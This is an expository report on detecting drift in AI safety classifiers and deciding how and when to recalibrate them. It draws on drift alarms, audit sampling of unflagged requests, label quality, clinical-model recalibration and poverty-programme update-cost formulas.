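This was an easy test, because the harmful share of the prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%. In a simulation where the new kind of prompt arrived at a steady low rate, the KS alarm detected the change at least 80% of the time only when those prompts made up 20% or more of the traffic. A rise in misuse from 0.1% to 1% of requests would be far too small for it to detect reliably. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But its results on varied harmless traffic conflicted, and in one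 run its false-alarm rate approached 100%.

The alarm's own threshold can also become miscalibrated. Leong built a more realistic harmless stream for one classifier by mixing in conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and resetting the threshold on mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The problem could be worse in live use, because the mixed stream left out every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

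In the main experiment, between 2.0% and 9.5% of unshifted streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier, but each stream was only 500 prompts long. A company with a million requests a day receives 2,000 streams of that length, so even the lowest rate would mean 40 false alarms a day. The company could use longer windows and a stricter threshold, but the alarm would then take much longer to respond to a real shift.

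Leong acknowledges a more basic limitation, that the alarm detects changes in scores rather than losses in accuracy. A surge of chemistry homework may change the scores a great deal even if the classifier judges every question correctly, while a concept shift can reduce accuracy without changing the scores.

### Estimating whether the classifier was right

Some monitors are designed to estimate accuracy more directly. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes on a guard model's internal activity to estimate the chance that each verdict was wrong under the company's own policy. They used separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harm and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something harmless. Separate probes beat a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

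When a probe estimates that a guard's verdict has more than a 50% chance of being wrong, the system reverses the verdict. Across three guards and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the guards had let through. In the 81% case, the guard's false-positive rate also rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. On data similar to their training data, the probes' estimates had a calibration error of only 1.1–1.4%.

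The same estimates can serve as an alarm that needs no labels, because a rise in verdicts that look wrong suggests the traffic has changed. To test this, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then mixed them one at a time into traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The share of the new category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, the system had processed roughly 7,300 items, about 420 of them from the new category.

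A plain KS alarm on the guard's scores did nearly as well. It also detected all 100 shifts, at a typical share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms on 90 clean streams, while the new method gave 14. The estimate of correctness therefore had no clear advantage over the raw scores as an alarm.

The probes are more useful for the repair that follows an alarm. Reviewers label 300 recent items, and the team uses these to update the probes, leaving the guard unchanged. It then tests the update on 300 other labelled items. It accepts the update if, compared with before the shift, the detection rate is no more than five percentage points lower and the false-positive rate is no more than five points higher. If the update fails, reviewers label another 300 items, up to four times in all.

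With this budget, 79 of the 100 episodes ended in an accepted repair, using a median of 600 labels. Removing the limit raised the number to 87, with up to 3,720 labels used. In the other 13, more labels for the probes didn't help, and the guard needed retraining. Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining it once, using 480 labels they already had. With a refitted probe, the retrained guard met the old standard in all five attempts.

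Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates detected more harm than the probes they replaced, and the median improvement across all 79 was 1.4 points. With 300 test items, the measured detection rate had a standard error of three to seven points, so some updates were probably accepted by chance. Many episodes may also have needed little repair.

The loop also depends on the alarm, because labels are collected only after it goes off. In five further runs, new categories arrived one after another, and after each repair the monitor treated the new mixture as normal. In two of these runs, the last category never set off the alarm. Without labels, nobody could tell whether the guard was handling that category well or missing most of it. To avoid this, a company has to collect some labels on a schedule, whether or not an alarm has gone off.

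Monitoring is harder when a service's privacy terms forbid people from reading users' inputs. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models on public labelled data to predict whether a guard's verdict was right. It tested on each of 13 datasets after training on the other 12, so every test involved a new population.

The best combination of guard and predictor had an expected calibration error of 20.6%. Assuming that every verdict was right would have given that guard an error of 30.7%. Errors in different score bands can partly cancel, so the estimate of overall accuracy could be off by less than 20 points, but a company without labels couldn't tell. Sandoval and Topcu's 1.1–1.4% is much lower largely because it was measured on familiar data. An estimator of correctness is itself a classifier, so its calibration can fail under the same shifts it is supposed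 to detect.

Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to rank verdicts, not to estimate accuracy. Overall, the three guards' verdicts had error rates of 31–42%. For each guard, the best predictor could pick out a subset, between 37.5% and 52% of the verdicts, with an error rate of 15%. A company could accept these verdicts and send the rest to a stronger automated check.

The most accurate predictor was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, given ten examples. The weakest guard's verdicts were right 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether they were right 84% of the time. But judging whether a verdict is right requires deciding whether the request is harmful. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger model classify the text again, which would explain why the gain was smaller for better guards.

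### Sampling the requests that nobody flagged

Measuring a classifier's performance directly requires labels from the new traffic, and the choice of requests to review matters as much as the number. Many companies already review flagged requests. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests with 0.1% prevalence, the classifier flagged 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Reviewing them all would show that precision is 8%. It would also give the false-positive rate almost exactly, because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the rate is close to 999 divided by 100,000, or about 1%.

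Reviewing only flagged cases can't establish the detection rate. If the classifier caught 90 harmful requests and missed 10, it detected 90% of them, but if it missed 910, it detected 9%. The flagged cases would be identical in both situations, so the only way to tell which one applies is to review requests that the classifier let through.

When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. They review a random sample of the documents it marked irrelevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from the e-discovery professional body ACEDS, gives an example with 100,000 discarded documents. Reviewers read 383 of them and find five relevant. The 95% interval for the share of discarded documents that are relevant is then about 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents.

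Missed misuse is usually much rarer, so a sample may contain none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful cases in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

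If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find no harm, the rate of missed harm is at most about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Finding one harmful request would raise that limit to about 1 in 6,300. How reassuring a limit of 1 in 10,000 is depends on how much harm the classifier catches, since that rate would mean 100 misses per million unflagged requests. If the classifier catches 900 harmful requests in the time it leaves a million unflagged, its detection rate is at least 90%, but if it catches only 20, the rate could be as low as 17%.

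Since most unflagged requests are obviously harmless, a company may prefer to sample more heavily where scores are higher. It divides traffic into score bands, samples each band at its own rate, and weights each reviewed case by the number of requests it represents. The invented example below has a threshold of 0.8 and a million unflagged requests.

| Score | Unflagged requests | Reviewed | Weight of each case | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
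|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 950,000 | 4,000 | 237.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 45,000 | 4,000 | 11.25 | 4 | 45 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | | 24 | 95 |

With the weights, the 24 harmful cases in the sample of 10,000 give an estimate of 95 misses in a million. Without them, the estimate would be 2,400, about 25 times too high. Most of the uncertainty is in the lowest band. By the rule of three, finding no harmful cases among the 4,000 sampled there still leaves an upper limit of about 710 misses. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 would have included about 9,500 requests from that band, and finding no harmful cases among them would have reduced the limit to 300.

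Sampling by score gives precise estimates of harmful items missed by a small margin, but less precise estimates of those confidently rated safe. Sandoval and Topcu report that the harmful items a guard misses tend to get confident "safe" verdicts. A company worried about skilled misusers should take a large share of its sample from the lowest score band, even though reviewers will find almost no harmful items there.

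Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts at random, giving a higher chance of selection to posts with more views or a higher risk score. Every post has some chance of selection, and the estimate weights each sampled post by the inverse of that chance. For the same number of labels, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples weighted by views alone.

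The estimate doesn't depend on the risk score being calibrated. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less informative in a simulation, the estimated prevalence stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its confidence interval became 63% wider. A decaying classifier therefore makes this kind of audit less precise without biasing it, which none of the label-free methods can guarantee. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. When the simulation sampled posts in proportion to the fourth power of the score, the interval was almost three times as wide as with the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights in the estimate.

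### The quality of the labels

These calculations assume that the reviewers label every case correctly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked when they report that a treatment had no side effects. If reviewers recognise only 60% of harmful requests, reading 30,000 cases is equivalent to reading 18,000 without error, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,000.

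When harm is rare, reviewers' false alarms matter even more. Suppose 3 of the 30,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones as harmful. They will report about 33 misses, of which 30 are mistakes. Dobi and colleagues show the same effect at a prevalence of 0.1%, where a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts would report 0.19%, almost double the true rate. The company can correct for this with the formula that estimates prevalence from a classifier's flag rate, if it knows the labeller's error rates accurately.

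A simpler remedy is to have experts check every case that the first reviewer marked as harmful, only 33 in the example. This removes most of the false alarms. It doesn't catch harmful requests that the first reviewer marked as harmless, and there are too many cases marked harmless to recheck them all. To measure these misses, a company can put cases with known answers into the review queue. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" labelled by subject experts, which Pinterest uses to test both its human reviewers and its language models.

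Reviewers can also be biased by knowing that every document in front of them has already been judged irrelevant, ACEDS warns. Someone who has just read 2,000 harmless requests and expects the next to be harmless too could easily miss a subtly harmful one. A company can reduce this bias by mixing flagged requests into the queue and hiding the scores.

Two careful reviewers may disagree because a policy is unclear, and a majority vote will produce a label without settling what the policy means. At Pinterest, experts study widely viewed violations that keep appearing in the samples and decide whether each reflects an ambiguity in the policy, a new threat or a labelling error. An ambiguity calls for clearer rules, while a new threat calls for better enforcement.

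Language models now do most of Pinterest's labelling, and Dobi and colleagues report that the models' F1 was within about 0.5% of human reviewers'. But the share of violations caught differed by more than ten percentage points between models. A company that switches labelling models could therefore see the measured rate of harm jump even though its traffic hasn't changed. Pinterest retests its labelling against the golden set and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

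A model judge that usually agrees with people can still be too unreliable for auditing unflagged requests. The model that supplied Sandoval and Topcu's labels agreed with human labels on 92–93% of items, which is good enough for comparing guards on a benchmark where harm is common. But in an audit where one unflagged request in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that disagreed with people on 7% of requests would produce hundreds of disputed labels for every real miss.

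A model judge may also share the classifier's blind spots. If the same model labels the training data and the audit sample, any kind of harm it doesn't recognise will go unlabelled in both, and the audit won't reveal that the classifier misses it. Human reviewers who know the relevant languages and fields are the best protection against this, even if they can check only a small part of the sample.

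### Errors in the poverty yardstick

Poverty researchers have measured what happens when labels are biased. The answers in a consumption survey depend on how interviewers ask the questions. In an experiment in Tanzania, researchers randomly assigned eight questionnaires to more than 4,000 households. Some households kept a diary of what they consumed, while others were asked to recall what they had consumed over periods ranging from the past week to the past year.

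*Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?* (Gazeaud, 2020) used these data to compare formulas fitted to the best diaries with formulas fitted to less reliable answers. Households that consumed more tended to understate their consumption more. These nonrandom errors biased the weights on household traits and reduced the formula's predictive performance by 5–27%.

The damage depended on how a programme used the predictions. With a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day, the less reliable surveys increased targeting errors by 10–34%. When the programme selected a fixed share of households, the effect was small and not statistically significant, according to Gazeaud's summary of the study, *A very poor means test?* Survey errors mostly shifted the predictions without changing the order of the households much.

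Dietrich and colleagues used the same experiment to train one formula on recalled consumption and another on diaries, then applied both to the same households. The recall formula classified 53% of the households as poor and the diary formula 39%, although the two formulas had similar overall accuracy. Recall understates consumption most in large households, probably because one person doesn't know what everyone else has eaten or bought. As a result, the recall formula was more likely to classify large households as poor than small ones that were equally poor.

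An ordinary programme would not discover this bias, because it has only one questionnaire, and a formula both trained and tested on recalled consumption would look well calibrated. The Tanzanian researchers could measure the bias only because they had a better measure of consumption for some of the households. An AI company can do the same on a small scale by having its best experts relabel part of the audit sample without seeing the first labels, then comparing the two sets of labels for each language and subject. Even the experts' labels are judgements under a policy, however, and no record can show what a user intended.

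### What each signal can establish

A monitor can also compare inputs instead of scores. Leong tested one that compares the classifier's internal representations of recent prompts with those of earlier ones, and it detected all 120 shifts tested. Such a monitor may catch a change that doesn't affect the scores, but a change in inputs is even weaker evidence of lost accuracy than a change in scores.

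| Signal | Labels from new traffic | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of inputs | none | The inputs have changed |
| KS alarm on scores | none | The scores have changed |
| Estimated correctness | none | Which verdicts to check first, and a loss of accuracy if the estimates are still calibrated |
| Review of flagged requests | a few hundred | Precision and, when harm is rare, the false-positive rate |
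| Audit sample of flagged and unflagged requests | often tens of thousands | A loss of accuracy, and a limit on missed harm |
| Audit sample with enough cases at every score level | more still | A loss of probability calibration |

Accuracy and calibration need separate checks, since a classifier can lose one and keep the other. The number of labels needed to check calibration depends on the score. For requests scoring around 0.85, 400 labels are enough to estimate the harmful share to within about four percentage points. For requests that should be harmful once in 10,000 cases, 400 labels would almost certainly include no harmful ones, and the upper limit on the harmful rate, by the rule of three, would be about 1 in 130. A company can therefore check within days whether its scores are calibrated for the requests it blocks, but for most of the requests it allows, it can only set an upper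 limit on the rate of harm.

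## Cost calculations for recalibration

When an audit shows that a classifier has lost its calibration, the company can choose between repairs that require very different amounts of work. Moving a threshold may take an afternoon, while relabelling the training data under a new policy can take months. Medical researchers worked out much of how to make this choice for models that predict a patient's risk, because a hospital that adopts another hospital's model often has too few patients to build its own.

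### Repairs from cheapest to dearest

In this table, z is a score on the log-odds scale.

| Repair | New score | What it corrects | Labels needed from the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | z | The false-positive rate | A few hundred with high scores |
| Shift the intercept | a + z | Scores that are all too high or too low | Enough to estimate the overall rate of harm |
| Fit a temperature | z / T | Scores that are too extreme or too cautious | Some at both high and low scores |
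| Refit intercept and slope (Platt scaling) | a + bz | Both of these errors in the scores | Somewhat more, across the range |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never falls as z rises | Errors that vary between score bands | Many in every band |
| Retrain | A new model | Poor ranking | Hundreds to many thousands |
| Relabel under a new policy, then retrain | A new model of a new target | A changed definition of harm | All the cases that the new rules affect |

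Moving a threshold requires little review, partly because harm is rare. Suppose a company wants to flag 0.1% of harmless requests and has a sample of 500,000 recent requests. Nearly all are harmless, so about 500 harmless requests should score above the threshold. Reviewers start with the highest score and work down until they have found 500 harmless requests, and the team sets the threshold there. The resulting rate of flagged harmless requests has a sampling error of about 5% of its value. But moving the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks requests, so the company may catch fewer harmful ones.

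Under label shift, the prevalence formula gives the size of an intercept shift without case-by-case labels, but two examples in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) show that it can be far off. The first is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause trouble. Of the patients used to develop the model, 20% had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, and 49% of them had indolent cancer. The formula would have multiplied everyone's predicted odds by about 4, but the labels showed that the right factor was about 13.

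The second model predicts death after a brain injury. The death rate was about 23% in the old population and 34% in the new one, yet the model needed no intercept shift. The new patients had worse recorded traits, so the model already gave them higher risks. The prevalence formula would have needlessly multiplied everyone's predicted odds of dying by a further 1.75.

The brain-injury model needed a steeper slope of 1.25. Patients with low predicted risks died less often than predicted, and those with high ones died more often. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes the opposite problem in two dementia models, which underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones even after researchers refitted the intercept. Platt scaling can correct both patterns. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends it for small datasets and describes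 temperature scaling as its one-parameter variant.

Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase instead of a line. Suppose 20% of the requests scoring 0.6 are harmful, 50% of those scoring 0.7 and 40% of those scoring 0.8. The last two rates are out of order, so the method merges the two groups and, if they are the same size, gives both a score of 0.45. Isotonic regression can correct a guard whose scores are accurate below 0.3 but far too high above 0.8, which a single slope can't do. But the height of each step depends only on the cases within it, so with few labels the steps fit noise.

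None of these repairs makes a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the prostate example, the chance that the model ranked an indolent cancer above a serious one was 75% both before and after recalibration. A guard that confuses harmful and harmless requests in Hindi needs retraining, which can take few labels if the developer starts from a capable language model. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that trained models needed 100 to 250 labels to pull reliably ahead on a hate-speech dataset, and 2,500 to 5,000 on a task with 64 categories. A retrained model also needs its scores and threshold recalibrated, so the cost of retraining includes the cost of these cheaper repairs.

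Relabelling is necessary when the definition of the target has changed. One medical model overestimated disease rates in a new study because it was built on data that used a different definition of cardiovascular disease. Lowering every score would have corrected the average, but the model would still have predicted disease under the old definition. Similarly, a company that starts allowing questions about drug interactions must relabel the affected training and test cases. If it only raises the threshold, it will also let through requests that the new policy still prohibits.

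### Why small samples favour small repairs

Retraining on a small sample can make a model worse. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted all seven weights of the prostate model on the 278 screened men, its predictions became too extreme. The corrected estimate of the calibration slope was 0.86, when it should have been 1. With only the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76. Shifting only the intercept avoided the problem.

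In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) repeated such repairs every quarter for six years. Their model predicted death within a year of a lung transplant, and each quarter included about 456 patients, of whom 60 died. The Brier score below is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

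| Quarterly repair | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Full refit on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |
| Full refit on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

The full refit on one quarter's data had only four deaths per estimated parameter, and it ranked patients worse than the unmodified model. Adding older data removed most of this loss in ranking accuracy, but the refit never did better than shifting the intercept. The comparison favored all the repairs because it tested each one on the next quarter's patients, whereas a hospital has to wait a year to learn who survived.

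Vergouwe and colleagues propose a series of tests for choosing a repair. The team updating the model first checks whether a full refit fits the new data significantly better than the original model. If it doesn't, the team keeps the original. Otherwise the team compares the refit with an intercept shift, then with a new intercept and slope, and uses the first of these that the refit doesn't significantly beat. In the transplant data, this procedure chose a full refit five times and did worse than always shifting the intercept, so a significant test result doesn't guarantee a better model.

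*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* also used a simple repair to keep a model for COVID-19 patients calibrated. The researchers updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points in a window of 2,000 patients. They refit the intercept and slope because this needed fewer patients than the alternatives, and found that refitting the intercept alone was almost as good.

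Retraining can also make a model worse if people acted on its earlier predictions. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model predicting deaths in intensive care lost 9–39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly identifies) after retraining. If doctors respond to a warning and save the patient, the warning looks like a mistake in the new data. An AI company could create the same problem by treating a blocked user who caused no harm as evidence that the block was unnecessary.

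The medical results concern models with about a dozen weights, so the sample sizes don't apply directly to a guard model with billions. It still makes sense to start with a small correction, because an intercept estimated from 60 harmful cases is much more reliable than 15 weights estimated from the same cases.

### Survey costs for poverty programmes

Poverty programmes that update a proxy means test pay mainly for a consumption survey to refit the formula and a sweep of the registry to update each household's data. Aiken and colleagues estimate a median cost of about $1.3 million for the survey and $31 million for the sweep. Survey costs ranged from about $246,000 for 5,016 households in Kyrgyzstan to $4.29 million for 14,400 in Yemen.

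To compare these costs with the benefits at stake, Aiken and colleagues divided them by the number of households in a registry. In dollars adjusted for local prices, the sweep costs $13.31 per household and the survey $3.33, for a total of $16.64. The survey's cost per household ranged from $0.40 to $10.87 across countries, partly because a survey costs about as much in a small country as in a large one.

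Some programmes may be able to refit a formula more cheaply. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes an experiment in Rio de Janeiro in which researchers interviewed 4,000 households from Brazil's social registry in detail about their incomes. They estimated that the refitted formula would reduce inclusion errors by 7–33% without changing exclusion errors. Such interviews work like an audit sample, and the researchers suggest doing them routinely, but after enrolment, so that applicants have less reason to hide income.

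Delaying an update also costs money, which Aiken and colleagues calculate as the extra benefits that go to the wrong households because the formula or the data are old. For a programme the size of Mexico's PROGRESA, with 2.6 million recipient households, they estimate that a five-year delay causes about 200,000 extra errors. In their published summary, they recommend that most programmes update both the formula and the registry every one to three years.

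### How long to wait between updates

A simple formula shows where such a recommendation comes from. Suppose each update costs K, and the yearly cost of errors grows by h for every year since the last update. With an update every T years, the programme pays K/T a year for updating. The extra cost of errors rises from zero to hT over each cycle, so it averages hT/2. The total yearly cost is

C(T) = K/T + hT/2

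A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, −K/T² + h/2 = 0, which gives

T = √(2K/h)

For the poverty programmes, K is $16.64 per registry household. The measured decay is 1.7 percentage points a year, so if the average benefit is $250 per registry household, h is 1.7% of $250, or $4.25. The best interval is then √(2 × 16.64/4.25), or about 2.8 years. If the average benefit is $1,000, h is $17 and the best interval is about 1.4 years. These averages include registry households that receive nothing, so a programme that pays $833 each to 30% of registry households has an average benefit of $250.

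The square root makes the answer fairly forgiving. Doubling the update cost lengthens the interval by only 41%, and updating twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by 25%. The usual delays of five to eight years are more expensive, especially for generous programmes:

| Average benefit per registry household | Yearly cost at the best interval | Updating every 5 years | Updating every 8 years |
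|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $11.90 | $14.00 | $19.10 |
| $1,000 | $23.80 | $45.80 | $70.10 |

Aiken and colleagues calculated the cost of 100 combinations of survey and sweep intervals, rather than using this formula, and chose the cheapest. They recommend updating somewhat more often for large benefits and less often for small ones.

| Average benefit per registry household | Interval from their search | Interval from the formula |
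|---|---|---|
| under $80 | 6–10 years | over 4.9 years |
| $80 to $250 | 2–4 years | 2.8–4.9 years |
| over $250 | 1–2 years | under 2.8 years |

The difference probably comes from how the rate of decay changes over time. The search used separate estimates of 1.85 points a year for old data and 0.65 for an old formula, which add up to nearly 2.5 points in the first year but overlap more as both get older. The interval formula uses a steady 1.7 points a year, which is too low at first and too high later. With 2.5 points, the interval for a $250 benefit falls to 2.3 years, and the best whole number of years is two.

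The formula also works for each expense separately. At a $250 benefit, it gives intervals of 2.0 years for the survey and 2.4 years for the sweep. The sweep costs four times as much, but old household data cause errors almost three times as fast, so the sweep is worth doing nearly as often as the survey.

The choice of what to count as a loss is more questionable. A benefit paid to a family just above the poverty line isn't entirely wasted, which would justify longer intervals between updates. But a destitute family may lose far more from exclusion than the money is worth to the family that got it instead. Using a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer families, Aiken and colleagues found that every programme paying more than $60 per registry household should update every year.

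### How many labels a certificate needs

To recalibrate a classifier, an AI company pays mostly for labels and testing. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels it takes to certify a system that acts only when it is confident, such as a moderator that automatically blocks comments scoring above some threshold. The certificate is a statistical guarantee that at least 90% of those actions are right.

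To get one, a team labels n of the system's actions and counts the mistakes, E. The system passes if one with a true error rate of 10% would make so few mistakes at most 5% of the time:

P(Binomial(n, 0.10) ≤ E) ≤ 0.05

The system can pass with 29 cases only if it makes no mistakes, but with 179 it can make up to 11. Priye and colleagues give 179 as the number needed for a system that is wrong 5% of the time to have an 80% chance of passing.

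Certifying several groups, such as languages or kinds of harm, requires more labels for each group because every certificate is another chance to pass a bad system. With fifty groups, the allowed chance of wrongly certifying each group has to fall from 5% to 0.1%.

| Groups | True error rate | Labels per group | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
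| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The last row is much higher because a true error rate of 9% is hard to distinguish from the limit of 10%. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the limit, so reducing the gap from five points to one multiplies the number by about 30. A language with 20 automatic blocks a day would supply 450 cases in about three weeks but take almost two years to supply 13,407, and the classifier would probably have changed by then.

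A company can widen the gap by raising the threshold, so that the system acts only on clearer cases and makes fewer mistakes. The company then needs fewer labels to certify the system, but the system handles less of the traffic.

### What repairs cost after a shift

Priye and colleagues also tested what happens when the population changes after certification. They used a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of them "out of scope" because they fit none of the assistant's categories. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3%, well below the certified 90%. The repairs gave these results, where coverage is the share of requests the system still handled:

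| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | New labels | no certificate | 0% |

In the first case, the company would keep its precision promise by handing more than half of the requests to people or another system. Reweighting with estimated proportions missed the 90% target, although it looks cheaper. The cost of a repair should therefore include the traffic that the classifier can no longer handle, which a labelling budget leaves out.

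The researchers created concept shift by turning a share of the confident, correct answers into errors. Raising the threshold does little against these errors because they are among the cases the system is most sure about. A shift that mostly affected cases the system was unsure about would be easier to repair, so these results are probably near the worst that a company would face.

Detection was also slow. Although the monitor in this experiment had labels for 5% of the traffic, an advantage over the label-free alarms, it detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of runs. Most of the affected requests would have gone through before anyone knew a repair was necessary.

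### An update schedule for an AI classifier

The interval formula works the same way for an AI classifier, though the costs are harder to find. The invented figures below are for a service that receives 30 million harmless and 3,000 harmful requests a month.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 3,200 at $15 | $48,000 |
| Retesting, including attacks by red-teamers | | $60,000 |
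| Cost of an update, K | | $108,000 |
| Monthly growth in the cost of false positives | rate rises by 0.01 points, or 3,000 requests, at $1 | $3,000 |
| Monthly growth in the cost of misses | detection falls by 0.5 points, or 15 requests, at $200 | $3,000 |
| Monthly growth in the total cost of errors, h | | $6,000 |

The best interval is √(216,000/6,000), or six months. Both the updates and the extra errors then cost an average of $18,000 a month.

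A cheaper repair justifies a shorter interval. Suppose the company can remove the growth in false positives by moving its threshold, and this requires ordinary reviewers to read 500 requests at $3 each, for a total of $1,500. The formula gives √(3,000/3,000), or one month. The company could move its threshold monthly and retrain about twice a year. But if the ranking is getting worse, each move will let more harmful requests through. If a team only moves the threshold, harmless users won't notice the decay while misses increase.

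The formula also assumes that errors grow at a steady, known rate. Poverty researchers can estimate that rate from household panels, but an AI classifier may work well for months and then fail within a day, after someone publishes a new jailbreak or the company changes the underlying model. Such events warrant an immediate check, even if none is scheduled. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) presents a method that forecasts how well both the current model and a retrained one would perform, then uses the uncertainty of those forecasts to help decide whether to retrain. This method is better suited to irregular decay, though it still requires users to assign a cost to each mistake.

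### Rare harms and small populations

The costs of misses and false positives above are similar only because a miss costs $200. For a classifier meant to prevent help with biological weapons, nearly every miss would be harmless, but a very few might contribute to a disaster. If the disaster would cost $10 billion and one miss in a million leads to it, each miss has an expected cost of $10,000, and the best interval between recalibrations is about five weeks. If one miss in 10,000 leads to it, the expected cost is $1 million and the best interval is less than four days.

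No data can settle which of these is right. Even if the company knew of 10,000 misses and none had led to a disaster, by the rule of three the chance that a miss leads to one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A four-day interval is also too short for careful retesting. For harms like this, a company would do better to choose a wide safety margin and add other safeguards than to calculate an update schedule from a number it can't know.

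The growth in misses is almost as hard to measure as their cost. To certify that the classifier catches at least 90% of harmful requests when it really catches 95%, the company needs a sample of 179 harmful requests, by the same calculation as for one group's precision. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the company would have to label about 1.8 million randomly chosen requests to find that many. At $15 each, the labels would cost $27 million, about 250 times the cost of the update. Sampling more heavily from requests with high scores would reduce this cost.

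The formula lets error rates rise higher in small populations, because the total cost of errors shrinks with the population while much of the cost of an update doesn't. Suppose a language supplies 1% of the traffic in the example and needs its own update. Its h is $60, so the formula gives an interval of 60 months. If the false-positive rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a month, it will reach 0.7% before the company updates the classifier, compared with a maximum of 0.16% for the main population.

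The formula gives this answer because it minimises total cost, and a language with few speakers adds little to the total. Just before an update, each of those speakers is still refused more than four times as often as a speaker of the main language. A company can avoid this by setting a maximum error rate for every language and updating whenever a language exceeds it. It can also add the small language to an update it is doing anyway. If the only extra expense is 500 labels at $15 each, K falls to $7,500 and the interval to about 16 months.

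### Pooling groups or calibrating each one

Instead of paying for separate labels, a company can pool several groups and fit one calibration to all of them. The pooled estimate is more precise but wrong for any group that differs from the average. A separate estimate has no such bias but depends on fewer labels. For a share p estimated from n labels, the separate estimate has the smaller expected squared error when

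n > p(1 − p) / b²

where b is the gap between the group's true share and the pooled one.

Suppose that 80% of all requests scoring around 0.8 are harmful, but only 70% of those in Amharic. The gap is 10 points, so calibrating Amharic separately is better with more than 21 Amharic labels. If the Amharic share were 78%, it would take about 430 labels. A company should therefore calibrate the groups that differ most separately, even if they are small, and can safely pool many of the others.

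When the company applies one cut-off to every group, the results can still differ between groups. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) divided prompts into clusters with similar content. In one cluster, a shared cut-off fell in the middle of the unsafe prompts' scores, while in two others it was above the scores of most unfamiliar but harmless prompts. The researchers therefore used a small labelled sample to rescale the scores in each cluster, without retraining the detector.

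Calibrating separately for too many groups uses up any realistic labeling budget. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested separate calibration on 1,000 classes of images. The system returned a set of possible labels for each image, and the set was supposed to include the right label at least 90% of the time in every class. With 15 labeled images per class, or 15,000 in total, the sets for the worst class included the right label only about 53% of the time.

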